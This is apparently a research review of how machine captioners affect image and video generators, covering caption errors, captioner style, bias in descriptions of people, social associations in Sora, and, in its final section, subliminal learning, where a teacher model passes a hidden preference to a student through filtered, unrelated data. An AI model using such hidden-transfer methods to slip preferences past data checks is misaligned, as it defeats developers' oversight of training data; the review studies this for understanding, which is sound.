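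Captions also often misdescribe camera movement. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding*, found that models often confuse a camera that travels with one that turns, and camera movement with object movement. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes similar faults in a published set of captions by GPT-4V, which worked from still frames and often called moving shots static.

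*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) shows how one misreading can affect a whole caption. In a short clip of small dark balls on a white surface, the camera moved forward. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the camera as still at first and then panning right, so it attributed the change in the picture to the balls rolling towards the viewer. The mistake led to false statements in all three parts of the description. A generator trained on many such captions could learn to move the camera when a user asks for rolling balls.

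In that study, people corrected six current models' descriptions of 196 clips. They found factual errors in 24.9% to 46.4% of captions, depending on the model, and important omissions in 13.9% to 23.9%. These are the percentages of captions with at least one fault, so they can't be compared directly with the precision levels in the experiment with letters. For example, a caption with one error among 30 statements counts as faulty but has a precision of 97%.

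Errors also tended to occur together in the same caption. Khedia and colleagues found that 34 of 250 four-part captions were wrong in every part, compared with about 4 expected if the errors were independent. A single misreading could cause this, but so could difficult clips or strict reviewers. The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B made the most factual errors but was best at dividing a clip into events, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer factual errors but left out more and was worst at dividing clips. Switching captioners may therefore change which mistakes a generator learns as well as how many.

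## Whether a captioner's style shows in the picture

Captioners differ in style as well as in their mistakes. One model may open with the camera angle and list every object in a photograph, while another writes a few plain sentences about the main subject. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences still show in pictures generated from the captions. They trained classifiers to identify which of three models had written a caption, first from the caption itself and then from a picture generated from it. The classifiers were almost always right when given the caption, but only about half the time when given the picture.

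### Recognising a captioner from its text

The study used 10,000 images, with 3,000 from each of three photo collections and 1,000 of handwritten digits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each described every image three times, in response to prompts ranging from "Describe the image" to a request for everything visible. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on the captions of 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. BERT correctly identified which model had written a caption 99.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. When the researchers added captions by a fourth model, Qwen3-VL, accuracy was still 99.53%.

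Some of the differences are easy to count:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phrases | "lighting suggests", "composition creates" | "slightly low angle", "eye level view" | "image depicts", "sunny day" |
| Basic colour words per caption | 2.96 | 5.18 | 2.09 |
| Captions with a finer colour term | 44% | 55% | 23% |
| Captions that mention framing or leading lines | 87% | 67% | 70% |

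Claude's captions focus on light and atmosphere, and Gemini's on viewpoint and detail. GPT-4o's are plainer. A language model that ranked the three captions of each image by detail put Gemini's first in 84% of cases and GPT-4o's last in 72%. These differences in detail partly explain the colour counts, since a longer caption has room for more colours. The figures for framing and leading lines are less certain than the colour counts because they depend on a very small language model's judgement. Qwen3-VL stood out for phrases about high contrast, a central subject and a shallow depth of field (a blurred background). The captioners for Motif-Video 2B and Cosmos 3 came from the same model family.

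*VibeCheck* (2024), a method for finding differences in style between models, gives independent evidence that framing is part of what makes a captioner recognisable. On 1,000 photographs, ten stylistic traits distinguished GPT-4V's captions from Gemini 1.5 Flash's 99.13% of the time. GPT-4V wrote more poetically and inferred people's emotions and personalities, while Gemini was more literal. For a photograph of a skateboarder by a beach, GPT-4V described a "daring" trick and a "moment of thrill and skill". Gemini mostly listed clothes and surroundings, although it added that the man seemed to be having fun.

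Tao and colleagues next altered the captions to find out where the signature lies. Shuffling the words of each caption barely changed the classifier's accuracy (99.42%), so it did not need word order. When two small Qwen models paraphrased the captions under three different instructions, accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 97.9%. A paraphrase replaces many of the words but keeps most of the content, so much of the signature must come from what each captioner mentions.

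### Recognising it from the picture

The researchers then used the captions by Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o as prompts for four image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and the newer FLUX.1-schnell. For each generator, they trained a classifier to predict which of the three models had written a picture's prompt. The highest accuracy was 49.85%, with FLUX.

People did worse than the classifiers on both tasks, but they too identified the captioner more accurately from captions than from pictures. Fifteen participants studied 50 examples with the answers and then judged 90 new captions each, and another fifteen did the same with pictures from FLUX. The first group named the right captioner for 78.37% of the captions. The second group did so for 41.63% of the pictures, even though they could compare each picture with the original image.

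Several controls tested possible explanations for the drop:

| Control | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captions reduced to keywords | 92.86% |
| FLUX pictures made from those keywords | 43.22% |
| Captions after encoding by T5 | 99.74% |
| Captions after encoding by CLIP | 94.14% |
| FLUX pictures, judged from CLIP's image features | 46.05% |
| Generated pictures, matched to one of their three candidate captions | 53.01% |

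The keyword control removes phrases such as "the image depicts", which describe nothing visible and which a generator should ignore. The keywords still identified the captioner in most cases, so the pictures also lost distinguishing information that was not in those phrases. In the last control, the classifier received the picture and all three captions of the original image, and had to pick the caption used as the prompt. Even then, it was right only slightly more than half the time.

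The encoder results are too weak to support Tao and colleagues' conclusion that the loss happens later, inside the generator. A classifier can recognise Gemini from an opening such as "Eye-level view of", so its success shows only that a few telltale words survive encoding. The colours and positions in the rest of the caption may still be lost at that stage. Many of the detailed captions must also have exceeded CLIP's 77-token limit, and *STRICT* (2025), a test of how well generators draw written text, cites an estimate that CLIP effectively uses only about 20 tokens.

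The generators did not follow some of the instructions in the captions. In one published example, a caption that specifies a high angle produced a picture at eye level. When GPT-5 ranked the pictures by detail, Gemini's large lead disappeared, and the pictures made from GPT-4o's short captions came out slightly ahead. The project page for *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* identifies this failure to render fine differences in detail, colour, texture and composition as the root cause of the low scores.

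### Does captioner style matter little?

These results suggest that if little of a captioner's style shows in the picture, developers can choose a captioner for its accuracy and disregard its style. Tao and colleagues lean toward this view, suggesting that mixing captions from several models may add biases to the text that never appear in the images.

But 50% is well above the one-third expected by chance, so some of the captioner's choices do reach the picture. The average doesn't show how evenly they do. Every picture might contain a faint trace of its captioner, or a quarter of the pictures might be unmistakable and the rest pure guesswork, which would also give an accuracy of about 50% (25% + 75% × 1/3). In the second case, the captioner's style would matter a great deal for some subjects.

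Tracing single pictures is also a poor way to detect a skew, even one large enough to matter across millions of pictures. In the occupation experiment by Brack and colleagues, replacing alt text with machine captions raised the share of men from 62% to 70%. Someone trying to tell which of the two generators made a picture, knowing only the person's gender, would do best to guess the machine-caption generator for a man and the alt-text generator for a woman. That guess would be right 54% of the time, the average of 70% and 38%, against 50% by chance.

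The 99.7% figure is also not a sensible ceiling for the pictures. If three captions of a photograph were complete and correct, a perfect generator would reproduce the photograph three times, and nobody could tell the results apart. The 76.7% that Tao and colleagues use as a reference point is a poor comparison too. It is the accuracy of the same kind of classifier at telling which of several collections a real photograph came from. Those collections contain different subjects, whereas the three captioners all described the same 10,000 images.

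Tao and colleagues expect captioners to become easier to recognise as generators follow prompts better, and they propose the tracing score as a measure of prompt following. The scores based on CLIP's image features fit this expectation, but the rise is small, from 41.67% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 44.76% for 2.1, 45.69% for XL and 46.05% for FLUX. Better prompt following can reveal a captioner only where its captions differ from others in what they assert or leave out. If captions also become more complete and accurate, these differences would shrink and the trend could reverse.

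Newer generators take in more of a long caption. *InfoVis* (2026), a study of generated presentation slides, found that FLUX.2-dev accepts specifications of 1,102 to 3,731 tokens in full, although it followed their content much less faithfully than the study's own model. In *DetailMaster* (2025), a test with long prompts, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 got over 90% of the attributes of the overall scene right. Even the best models tested, GPT Image-1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, got only about 50% right for the attributes and positions of characters and the relations between objects. A captioner's description of the whole scene may therefore appear in the picture more reliably than its description of a coat or a cup.

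On some tasks, people can see differences between captioners in the generated pictures. In a test of the captioning method *ScaleCap* (2025), FLUX generated pictures from three captioners' descriptions of 50 images, and 25 volunteers ranked the pictures by likeness to the originals. Pictures made from ScaleCap's captions ranked above those from GPT-4o's and far above those from Qwen2-VL-72B's. The test was small, was run by the method's developers, and concerned completeness more than style, but it suggests that a captioner's omissions can be visible in the picture.

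### Response to prompts and transfer through training

The main limit on the reassuring argument is that none of the four generators had trained on the captions in the study. Tao and colleagues kept each generator fixed and changed its prompts. To measure transfer through training, an experimenter has to change the training captions and keep the images and test prompts the same, as Brack and colleagues did.

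The two tests can give opposite answers. In the earlier example of 500 men and 500 women in suits, the captioner writes "executive" for 40% of the men and 10% of the women. A second captioner writes it for 25% of each. Both use the word 250 times, and if they caption everyone else the same way, their two sets of captions contain exactly the same texts in the same numbers. No classifier could tell the sets apart, and a fixed generator would make the same range of pictures from both. Yet a perfect generator trained on the first set would show men for 80% of "executive" prompts, and one trained on the second would do so for 50%.

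The difference is entirely in which clip received which caption. Tao and colleagues gave their text classifier only captions and their image classifier only generated pictures. Without the original images, neither could detect a skew of this kind, however large.

If a captioner adds "cinematic" to every caption, a fixed generator will make all its pictures look cinematic, and a classifier will easily recognise the captioner from them. In training, however, an ideal generator would learn nothing from the word, just as it would learn nothing from "serene" if the captioner called every bathroom that.

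A captioner's habit can push pictures in opposite directions, depending on whether its captions are used as prompts or as training data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 photographs have blurred backgrounds and a captioner mentions the blur in 90% of them. Its captions will produce more blur as prompts than captions that never mention it. But if a generator is trained on all 1,000 photographs and their captions, the captions that don't mention blur belong to 30 blurred photographs and 700 sharp ones. A perfect generator would therefore show blur for only 4% of prompts that don't ask for it. If the captioner never mentioned blur, the figure would be 30%.

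The place to look for transfer is therefore a generator's defaults, which differ markedly between generators. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave identical prompts to four leading open generators and trained a classifier to identify which one made each picture. On new prompts, it was right 100% of the time. This can't be compared directly with the 50% for captioners, because fine texture alone was enough to identify the generator in 99.76% of cases, and pictures from a single generator share its texture whoever wrote the prompt.

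Peng and colleagues also had three vision-language models describe only the style or the background of each picture, neither of which the prompts had specified. A simple classifier identified the generator from these descriptions 66% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. All three vision-language models tended to describe FLUX.2's backgrounds as warm, HunyuanImage's as sunlit, and Qwen-Image's as dark and green. Training captions are only one possible cause of these differences, as with the differences among the 13 generators that Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared.

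### Repeating the exchange a hundred times

If one pass from caption to picture leaves only a faint trace of the captioner, many passes might make it visible. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau tried this in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025) by running a captioner and a generator in a loop. A language model wrote one-sentence scenes, and a search program kept the 100 that differed most from one another. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from each sentence. The captioner LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, the generator made a new picture from that description, and so on for 100 rounds. The researchers repeated this at seven temperature settings for the captioner, which gave 700 runs.

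The content changed quickly at first, then settled into a slower, steady rate of change after about 20 rounds. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through people reading in a library and ended in a luxurious room decorated in red. Across all the runs, a few subjects recurred in the final pictures, including lighthouses in storms, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music".

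The number 12 deserves little weight, because the sorting method divides any collection of texts into groups and the best number of groups varied with the temperature. The published pictures are better evidence, because the same scenes recur after very different beginnings.

A second experiment combined four captioners with four generators and ran each pair from 40 starting points. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, and the choice of generator explained 0.2%. Most of the variation remained unexplained. The captioner seems to matter more than the generator, though the researchers measured change by comparing successive descriptions, all of which the captioner had written. A captioner that varies its wording would score high even if the pictures stayed the same.

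The instructions also encouraged the outcome. Hintze and colleagues asked for framing by telling the captioner to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", and the 50-word limit forced it to drop details. They suggest that the recurring scenes reflect an excess of stock photographs and tourist pictures in the models' training data, but they did not test this by varying the data.

Shorter loops with other models also changed the content. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, had GPT-4o describe pictures and DALL-E 3 redraw them for five rounds. Even when the first prompt named only one thing, that thing had vanished or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases. They also tested pairs of things on systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen. Pairs that survived in one system tended to survive in the others, with correlations of about 0.5, so models from different companies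 partly share the tendencies that these loops reveal.

A single round of captioning and regeneration can change the people in a picture. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) started from real photographs and asked LLaVA-Next to describe only the person's activity or emotion. Most descriptions used neutral words such as "person" and gave no age, so Stable Diffusion 3.5 supplied those details from its own defaults. The people it drew looked younger than the originals and, in the emotion images, were more often women. LLaVA-Next also judged the age and gender of the people, so its errors could have affected the measured shift.

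Loops add to the study of single pictures by showing that small changes can accumulate in a consistent direction, and that omissions matter as well as wording. But the models in all three studies stayed frozen, so no word acquired a new meaning for the generator, and each round still measured how a fixed generator responds to a prompt.

Recaptioning also lacks the feedback that drives these loops. In an ordinary training set, the captioner describes each real photograph once and doesn't change it. Even if a caption describes a modest library as palatial, the generator still trains on a photograph of the modest library. Training resembles the loops more closely when developers add generated pictures, because a later captioner then describes an earlier generator's output. Even then, the captioner does not necessarily make matters worse. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*,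 Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) repeatedly retrained their models on generated data and found that the models declined less when a frozen model relabelled the data before each round.

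## How people are described, and the associations measured in Sora

When a clip shows a person, the captioner may mention gender, race, religion or mood. If it does so differently for different groups, the generator could learn those differences as social norms. Researchers have measured such differences in captioners, and others have measured social associations in Sora's videos. But these studies examined different systems, so they don't directly establish a link between the two.

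### Gender in captions

Current captioners make few errors about gender when a photograph shows it clearly. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, had six open vision-language models caption 2,130 photographs of one person each, half of them men. The error rate on men minus the error rate on women ranged from −1.69 to 0.19 percentage points. It was 0.19 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that NVIDIA fine-tuned into the captioners for Cosmos 3. The gaps were much larger when the models had to choose between "his" and "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her patient", ranging from −45.36 to 35.91 points.

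This test counts a caption without a gendered word as correct, so the error gap can't show whether a captioner mentions gender more often for one group than another. A captioner that correctly named the gender of 90% of men and 50% of women, and left it out for the rest, would score perfectly. But as in the example of the mechanics, the generator's default would lean towards women, because their gender is mentioned less often.

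Xiang and colleagues also gave the models sample captions to imitate. When all eight samples described men, five of the six models shifted towards more errors on women. Samples describing only women shifted four of the six in the opposite direction. These shifts were smaller in captions than in the pronoun test, and standard measures of caption quality barely reflected them. A developer who puts a few sample captions in the captioner's prompt could therefore introduce a skew without noticing it.

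Captioners differ more when gender is not visible. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on generated pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. When asked what the person was doing, two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost always avoided mentioning gender, but LLaVA described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as male. When the researchers made the models guess the worker's gender, all four called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

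A captioner's guesses about gender enter training only if it writes them down, but a caption format with a compulsory gender field might force it to. If a captioner writes "man" or "woman" whenever it can tell the person's gender and the neutral "person" otherwise, the captions without a gendered word will mostly describe people seen from behind or hidden by equipment. A generator that reproduced these patterns perfectly would then tend to hide the face when given the prompt "a firefighter".

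### Race, religion and culture

For *VisBias* (2025), Huang, Qin and colleagues collected 700 photographs with equal numbers of men and women, five racial groups and seven occupations. They had five vision-language models and Midjourney's description tool describe each photograph 16 times, then looked for words that were unusually common for one group. "Black" and "Asian" were prominent in descriptions of those groups, while "White" appeared far less often for white people. "Muslim" appeared only for Middle Eastern people, and "doctor" mainly for men, even though the collection had as many female doctors as male ones. Some other differences may come from the photographs, which the researchers found through Google. For example, "desk" and "laptop" were typical of the descriptions of Asian people, whose photographs may have contained more desks.

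If captions mention race mainly for people who are not white, a generator trained on them would overrepresent white people when a prompt doesn't mention race. Suppose a training set has 1,000 clips of doctors, 700 of them white, and the captioner mentions race for 5% of the white doctors and 60% of the others. The captions that don't mention race then describe 665 white doctors and 120 others. A generator that matched this data perfectly would show a white doctor 85% of the time for the prompt "a doctor", compared with 70% in the footage. These figures are invented, but the direction of the shift follows from the pattern Huang and colleagues found.

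Captioners that do name race often get it wrong. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports LLaVA's results on FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled by gender and race. LLaVA identified gender correctly for 96% of the faces. It identified race correctly for 99% of East Asian faces, 80% of white faces, 24% of Latino faces and 8% of Southeast Asian faces. When the pictures included more background, its accuracy on race rose by 27 points for Latino faces and fell by 18 for white faces, so the setting influenced the label. A generator trained on such labels could learn to associate a group with certain surroundings.

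Descriptions of cultural objects can lose what makes an object distinctive. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, took 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, had five models describe each one, and generated pictures from the descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini then tried to name each object's culture from the picture alone. It was right for 52.14% of the original photographs and 54.55% to 59.09% of the generated pictures, depending on which model wrote the description. But it identified the specific object in only 0.49% of the generated pictures, compared with 2.67% of the photographs. The descriptions placed objects in broad traditions, and some changed visible details, such as turning yellow into gold.

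The increase in recognised cultures was statistically clear for only two of the five models. One was GPT-4.1-mini itself, which may have recognised its own idea of a culture. Curators' texts, available for 230 of the objects, produced no increase. As in the work of Tao and colleagues, the descriptions were prompts for a fixed generator, which filled in whatever they left out. In training, the generator would be given an image of the actual object, so a description that says only "a Chinese vase" would not make the vase more typical, but it would give the generator no words for the details that set the vase apart.

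### Captions that avoid naming identity

Some researchers recommend that models describe visible features instead of guessing a person's gender, race or disability. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested whether readers find such features gender-neutral. They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to use each of 316 features, such as a defined jawline, to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. For 53% of the features, the association with one gender was significantly stronger than with the others.

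A generator learns a phrase from the pictures paired with it, not directly from readers' associations. If a captioner wrote "defined jawline" equally often for men and women, the phrase would carry no information about gender, but a captioner that learned from human writing may well use it unevenly. Wan and colleagues found that 16 language models partly reproduced the human ratings. A generator's text encoder could have similar associations, but the researchers did not test the encoders that generators use.

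If captions never mentioned gender or race, a perfect generator's defaults would match its training footage, because the captions could no longer mention those traits more often for some groups than for others. Users would have less control, though, because the result of a prompt such as "a Black woman repairing a car" would depend on what the text encoder had learned about "Black" and "woman" from other text.

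### A classifier trained on machine-written captions

Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, made an early comparison of bias after training on web text and on machine captions. They trained one CLIP model on web text and another on captions by BLIP-2, then tested how often each recognised the gender of faces in the FairFace dataset. CLIP models do not generate anything. The table shows results for three of the seven racial groups.

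| Faces | Trained on web text | Trained on BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 93.0% | 87.2% |
| Black women | 20.3% | 36.9% |
| White men | 88.8% | 73.7% |
| White women | 47.1% | 70.8% |
| East Asian men | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| East Asian women | 56.8% | 78.4% |

In all seven groups, the model trained on BLIP-2 captions was more accurate for women and less accurate for men than the model trained on web text. Overall accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points. Much of the change came from classifying fewer faces as male. With men and women weighted equally, the share of white faces classified as male fell from 71% to 51%. For Black faces, the share fell from 86% to 75%, and the model trained on BLIP-2 captions still misclassified most Black women.

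The images also differed between the two models. Nguyen and colleagues kept the 30% of image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as the best matches, so changing the text changed which images were kept. The result therefore cannot be attributed to the captions alone. It is also weak evidence about a generator's defaults, because a generator has to invent a face from words, whereas a classifier chooses a word for a face it is given. Still, the result makes it plausible that recaptioning can change what a model learns about gender, and that the change can reduce an existing bias.

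### How VEAT measures associations in Sora

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, January 2026) presents the Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT), which measures social associations in videos. VEAT adapts a method for measuring associations in word vectors. That method is based on a psychological test of how quickly people pair groups with pleasant or unpleasant words.

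The researchers made 3,660 five-second videos with Sora, in sets of 30. For social groups, the prompt was "A video of the face of a/an ___ on a gray background". Other sets came from pleasant words such as "love", "health" and "friend", or unpleasant ones such as "murder", "filth" and "grief". CLIP's image encoder turned 20 frames of each video into vectors, and their average represented the video. Each video x then received a score:

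s(x) = average similarity to the pleasant videos − average similarity to the unpleasant videos

To compare groups X and Y, the researchers calculated an effect size:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across both groups combined. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because a difference between the groups also increases σ, d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size.

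The test gave the expected results for non-social subjects. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects (d = 1.54), and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons (d = 1.18). Across ten subjects, including lakes, rainbows and garbage dumps, the scores correlated at 0.91 with human ratings of pleasantness.

| More pleasant group | Compared with | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 |
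| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
| European American women | European American men | 1.15 |
| African American women | European American men | 1.35 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 (not significant) |

Prompts with typical first names instead of group labels gave a similar racial difference (1.04). The test found no significant racial difference among women, so a general statement about race would leave out a strong interaction with gender.

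It is less clear what the scores reflect. Some African American faces may have had sterner expressions. Or Sora may have shown mostly white people in its videos for "love" and "friend", and CLIP may have matched faces by skin colour. CLIP also has social associations, which could affect the scores even if the faces differed only in race. Human annotators checked the results for occupations and awards, but the checks on pleasantness used subjects such as lakes and fires. Running the same test on real videos of people with matched expressions would show how much CLIP contributes.

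### Occupations and awards

Sun and colleagues also compared videos for 17 occupations and seven awards with videos of men and women and of European and African Americans. The more men worked in an occupation in the United States, the more its videos resembled those of men (r = 0.93). The same pattern held for white workers and resemblance to videos of European Americans (r = 0.83). Videos for five occupations with relatively many Black workers were still slightly closer, on average, to those of European Americans than to those of African Americans (d = 0.27, compared with 0.93 for occupations the researchers classed as white).

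For the awards, the correlations were 0.88 with the share of male winners and 0.99 with the share of winners who were not Black. The Nobel Peace Prize, with 12 Black winners out of 111, largely determines the second correlation, because five of the awards have had at most one Black winner each.

A high correlation shows that the occupations are ranked in roughly the right order, but the proportions can still be far off. Annotators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos of doctors, while about 63% of US doctors are men. VEAT did not detect this imbalance and gave doctors a gender effect of −0.04, because work clothes influenced the similarity scores. When the researchers compared the videos with videos of male and female doctors, instead of men and women in general, the effect exceeded 0.8. For occupations, counting the people in the videos is more reliable than VEAT's standard score.

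Most of these videos showed a face against a grey background. The researchers also made 30 videos with more natural prompts, such as a librarian putting a book back on a shelf, and annotators saw broadly the same patterns.

### Asking Sora to avoid stereotypes

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompts for occupations and awards: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A second version said "response" instead of "output". Both versions moved the videos towards women and African Americans, whatever the starting point. This brought the measured associations close to zero for several occupations dominated by men or white people, but it also made videos of nurses and elementary school teachers more strongly female. For the Nobel Peace Prize, which already leaned slightly towards women, d moved from −0.10 to −0.23 with one version and −0.26 with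 the other.

For janitors, postal workers and security guards, the racial effect changed from leaning European American to leaning African American. This is more accurately called an overcorrection, although Sun and colleagues describe it as making bias worse for occupations already associated with Black people. The wording also mattered, because only the version with "output" significantly reduced the racial effect for awards.

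Because GPT expands short prompts for Sora, the extra sentence may have changed the expanded prompt rather than how the generator interprets "nurse". The experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

### Why the associations cannot be assigned to the captioner

A captioner could have produced Sora's associations. If it labeled smiling white people "friends" more often than smiling Black people, a generator trained on its captions would learn to associate friendship more with white people, even if the footage was balanced. But the same result could also come from the footage, the text encoder, later tuning or prompt rewriting, and OpenAI has not released the material needed to determine which was responsible. Sun and colleagues point to internet-scale training data.

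Similar patterns exist in web text that people wrote, so associations like Sora's can arise without a machine captioner. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in a public collection of web images. Of the alt text that wasn't neutral, 21% was negative for images of women, compared with 33% for men. The text was among the most positive for white people and most negative for Middle Eastern people.

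Girrbach and colleagues also measured how well such patterns predict a generator's output. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "client", they calculated the share of women among images whose alt text contained the word. This share explained about 64% of the variation in gender between categories in Stable Diffusion's pictures. However, the share measures p(x|c), which depends both on which images exist, p(x), and on which of them people labelled with the word, q(c|x), so it cannot separate the two effects.

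Tuning after the main training can change the balance of men and women even when the captions stay the same. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned an open video generator with three reward models, which predict what pictures people prefer. On prompts for a "person" of a stated ethnicity doing one of 42 activities, the original generator showed men about 90% of the time. After tuning, the share was 96%, 61% or 69%, depending on the reward model. The drops to 61% and 69% are larger than the eight-point change Brack and colleagues measured when they replaced an image generator's training captions, although the systems and tests differ.

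To locate the source of a skew in Sora, researchers would need access to several stages. The table gives invented figures for doctors.

| What researchers would count | Share of men | Likely source of the change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All training clips of doctors | 65% | – |
| Clips captioned "doctor" without a gendered word | 75% | Captioner's wording |
| Videos from the generator before tuning, with plain prompts | 82% | Text encoder, imperfect learning and sampling |
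| Videos after tuning | 86% | Tuning |
| Videos from the finished product | 90% | Prompt rewriting and product filters |

People would have to identify the doctors in the first row by watching the clips, because searching the captions would miss doctors whom the captioner called nurses. The counts would suggest where the skew arose, but confirming the captioner's part would require retraining the generator several times and changing only the captions. Experiments on an open generator could show that a captioner can cause such associations, but showing whether OpenAI's captioner caused those in Sora would require OpenAI's own material.

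### What consistent captions could improve

Machine captions can also weaken associations that people put into web text. Girrbach and colleagues found that images with crime-related words in their alt text showed men 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. When the researchers had InternVL3-8B describe the people in the same collection, its captions rarely included crime-related words. A caption that describes clothing and posture would not normally mention an arrest reported in the article around the photograph. The captions were also positive overall, so the captioner may have added its own framing.

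Describing visible attributes consistently would also give users more control. In the example of 700 white doctors and 300 others, suppose the captioner correctly names race for 90% of each group. The captions that omit race then belong to 70 white doctors and 30 others, so when a prompt doesn't mention race, a perfect generator would match the proportions in the footage. The other 900 captions teach it what the words for race mean, so users can ask for the people they want. In the occupation experiment by Brack and colleagues, accurate machine captions brought the average gender balance closer to that of the training pictures.

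Matching the footage is an improvement only if the footage is a reasonable standard. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear, and found about four times as many white people as Black people. Consistent captions would preserve those proportions by default. Frequent labels would also teach the generator more errors about groups that captioners often misidentify, such as Southeast Asian people, unless the captioner became more accurate.

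## Whether hidden preferences can pass from captioner to generator

Someone with access to the captions and footage could in principle find every skew described so far by counting which words go with which clips. Experiments on language models suggest that a model's output can also carry preferences that such a count would miss. If captions could carry them too, a developer could check every caption for accuracy and framing and still pass a preference from the captioner to the generator.

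Researchers call this effect subliminal learning, after a 2025 paper of that name by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any output that referred to the preference, they fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the numbers. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Preference here means only a tendency to give one answer more often than others. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the preference did not transfer.

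### Why unrelated numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the shared starting point. Let θ stand for the base model's weights, the list of numbers that determines its output. Suppose fine-tuning gives the teacher its preference by changing the weights to θ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε is its size, which is small. The same weights produce all the model's output, so the change also slightly alters the numbers the teacher writes. To a first approximation, its output on the number task differs from the base model's by εJΔ, where the matrix J contains the effect of each weight on each output.

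The student starts at θ. In the simplest case, it takes a small training step that reduces the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights then change by

δ = ηε JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The part of this step that points in the teacher's direction is

δ · Δ = ηε |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so on any task the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to Δ. Moving along Δ made the teacher favour owls, so it tends to do the same to the student. The rest of the step could still work against the preference, so the effect is plausible but not guaranteed. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its J is a different matrix and each weight plays a different role, so the argument no longer applies.

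The alignment can be very weak. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured it in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's unrelated outputs. About 78% of the training steps also pointed towards better digit recognition, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, meaning the two directions were almost at right angles. Such a weak push matters only because training repeats it many times.

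An instruction such as "you love owls" does not change the teacher's weights, so its effect on the student needs a further explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction acts like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal state, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own.

### How much the shared base matters

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common. They used small language models, mostly from the Pythia family, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an untuned model. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and by how much.

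| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the two lowest rates would rarely occur by chance. Preferences can therefore pass between models that do not share a base, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that a shared base was necessary. But preferences passed far more strongly between copies of the same model. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

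The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. Recaptioning uses finished text, so the results in the table are more relevant to it.

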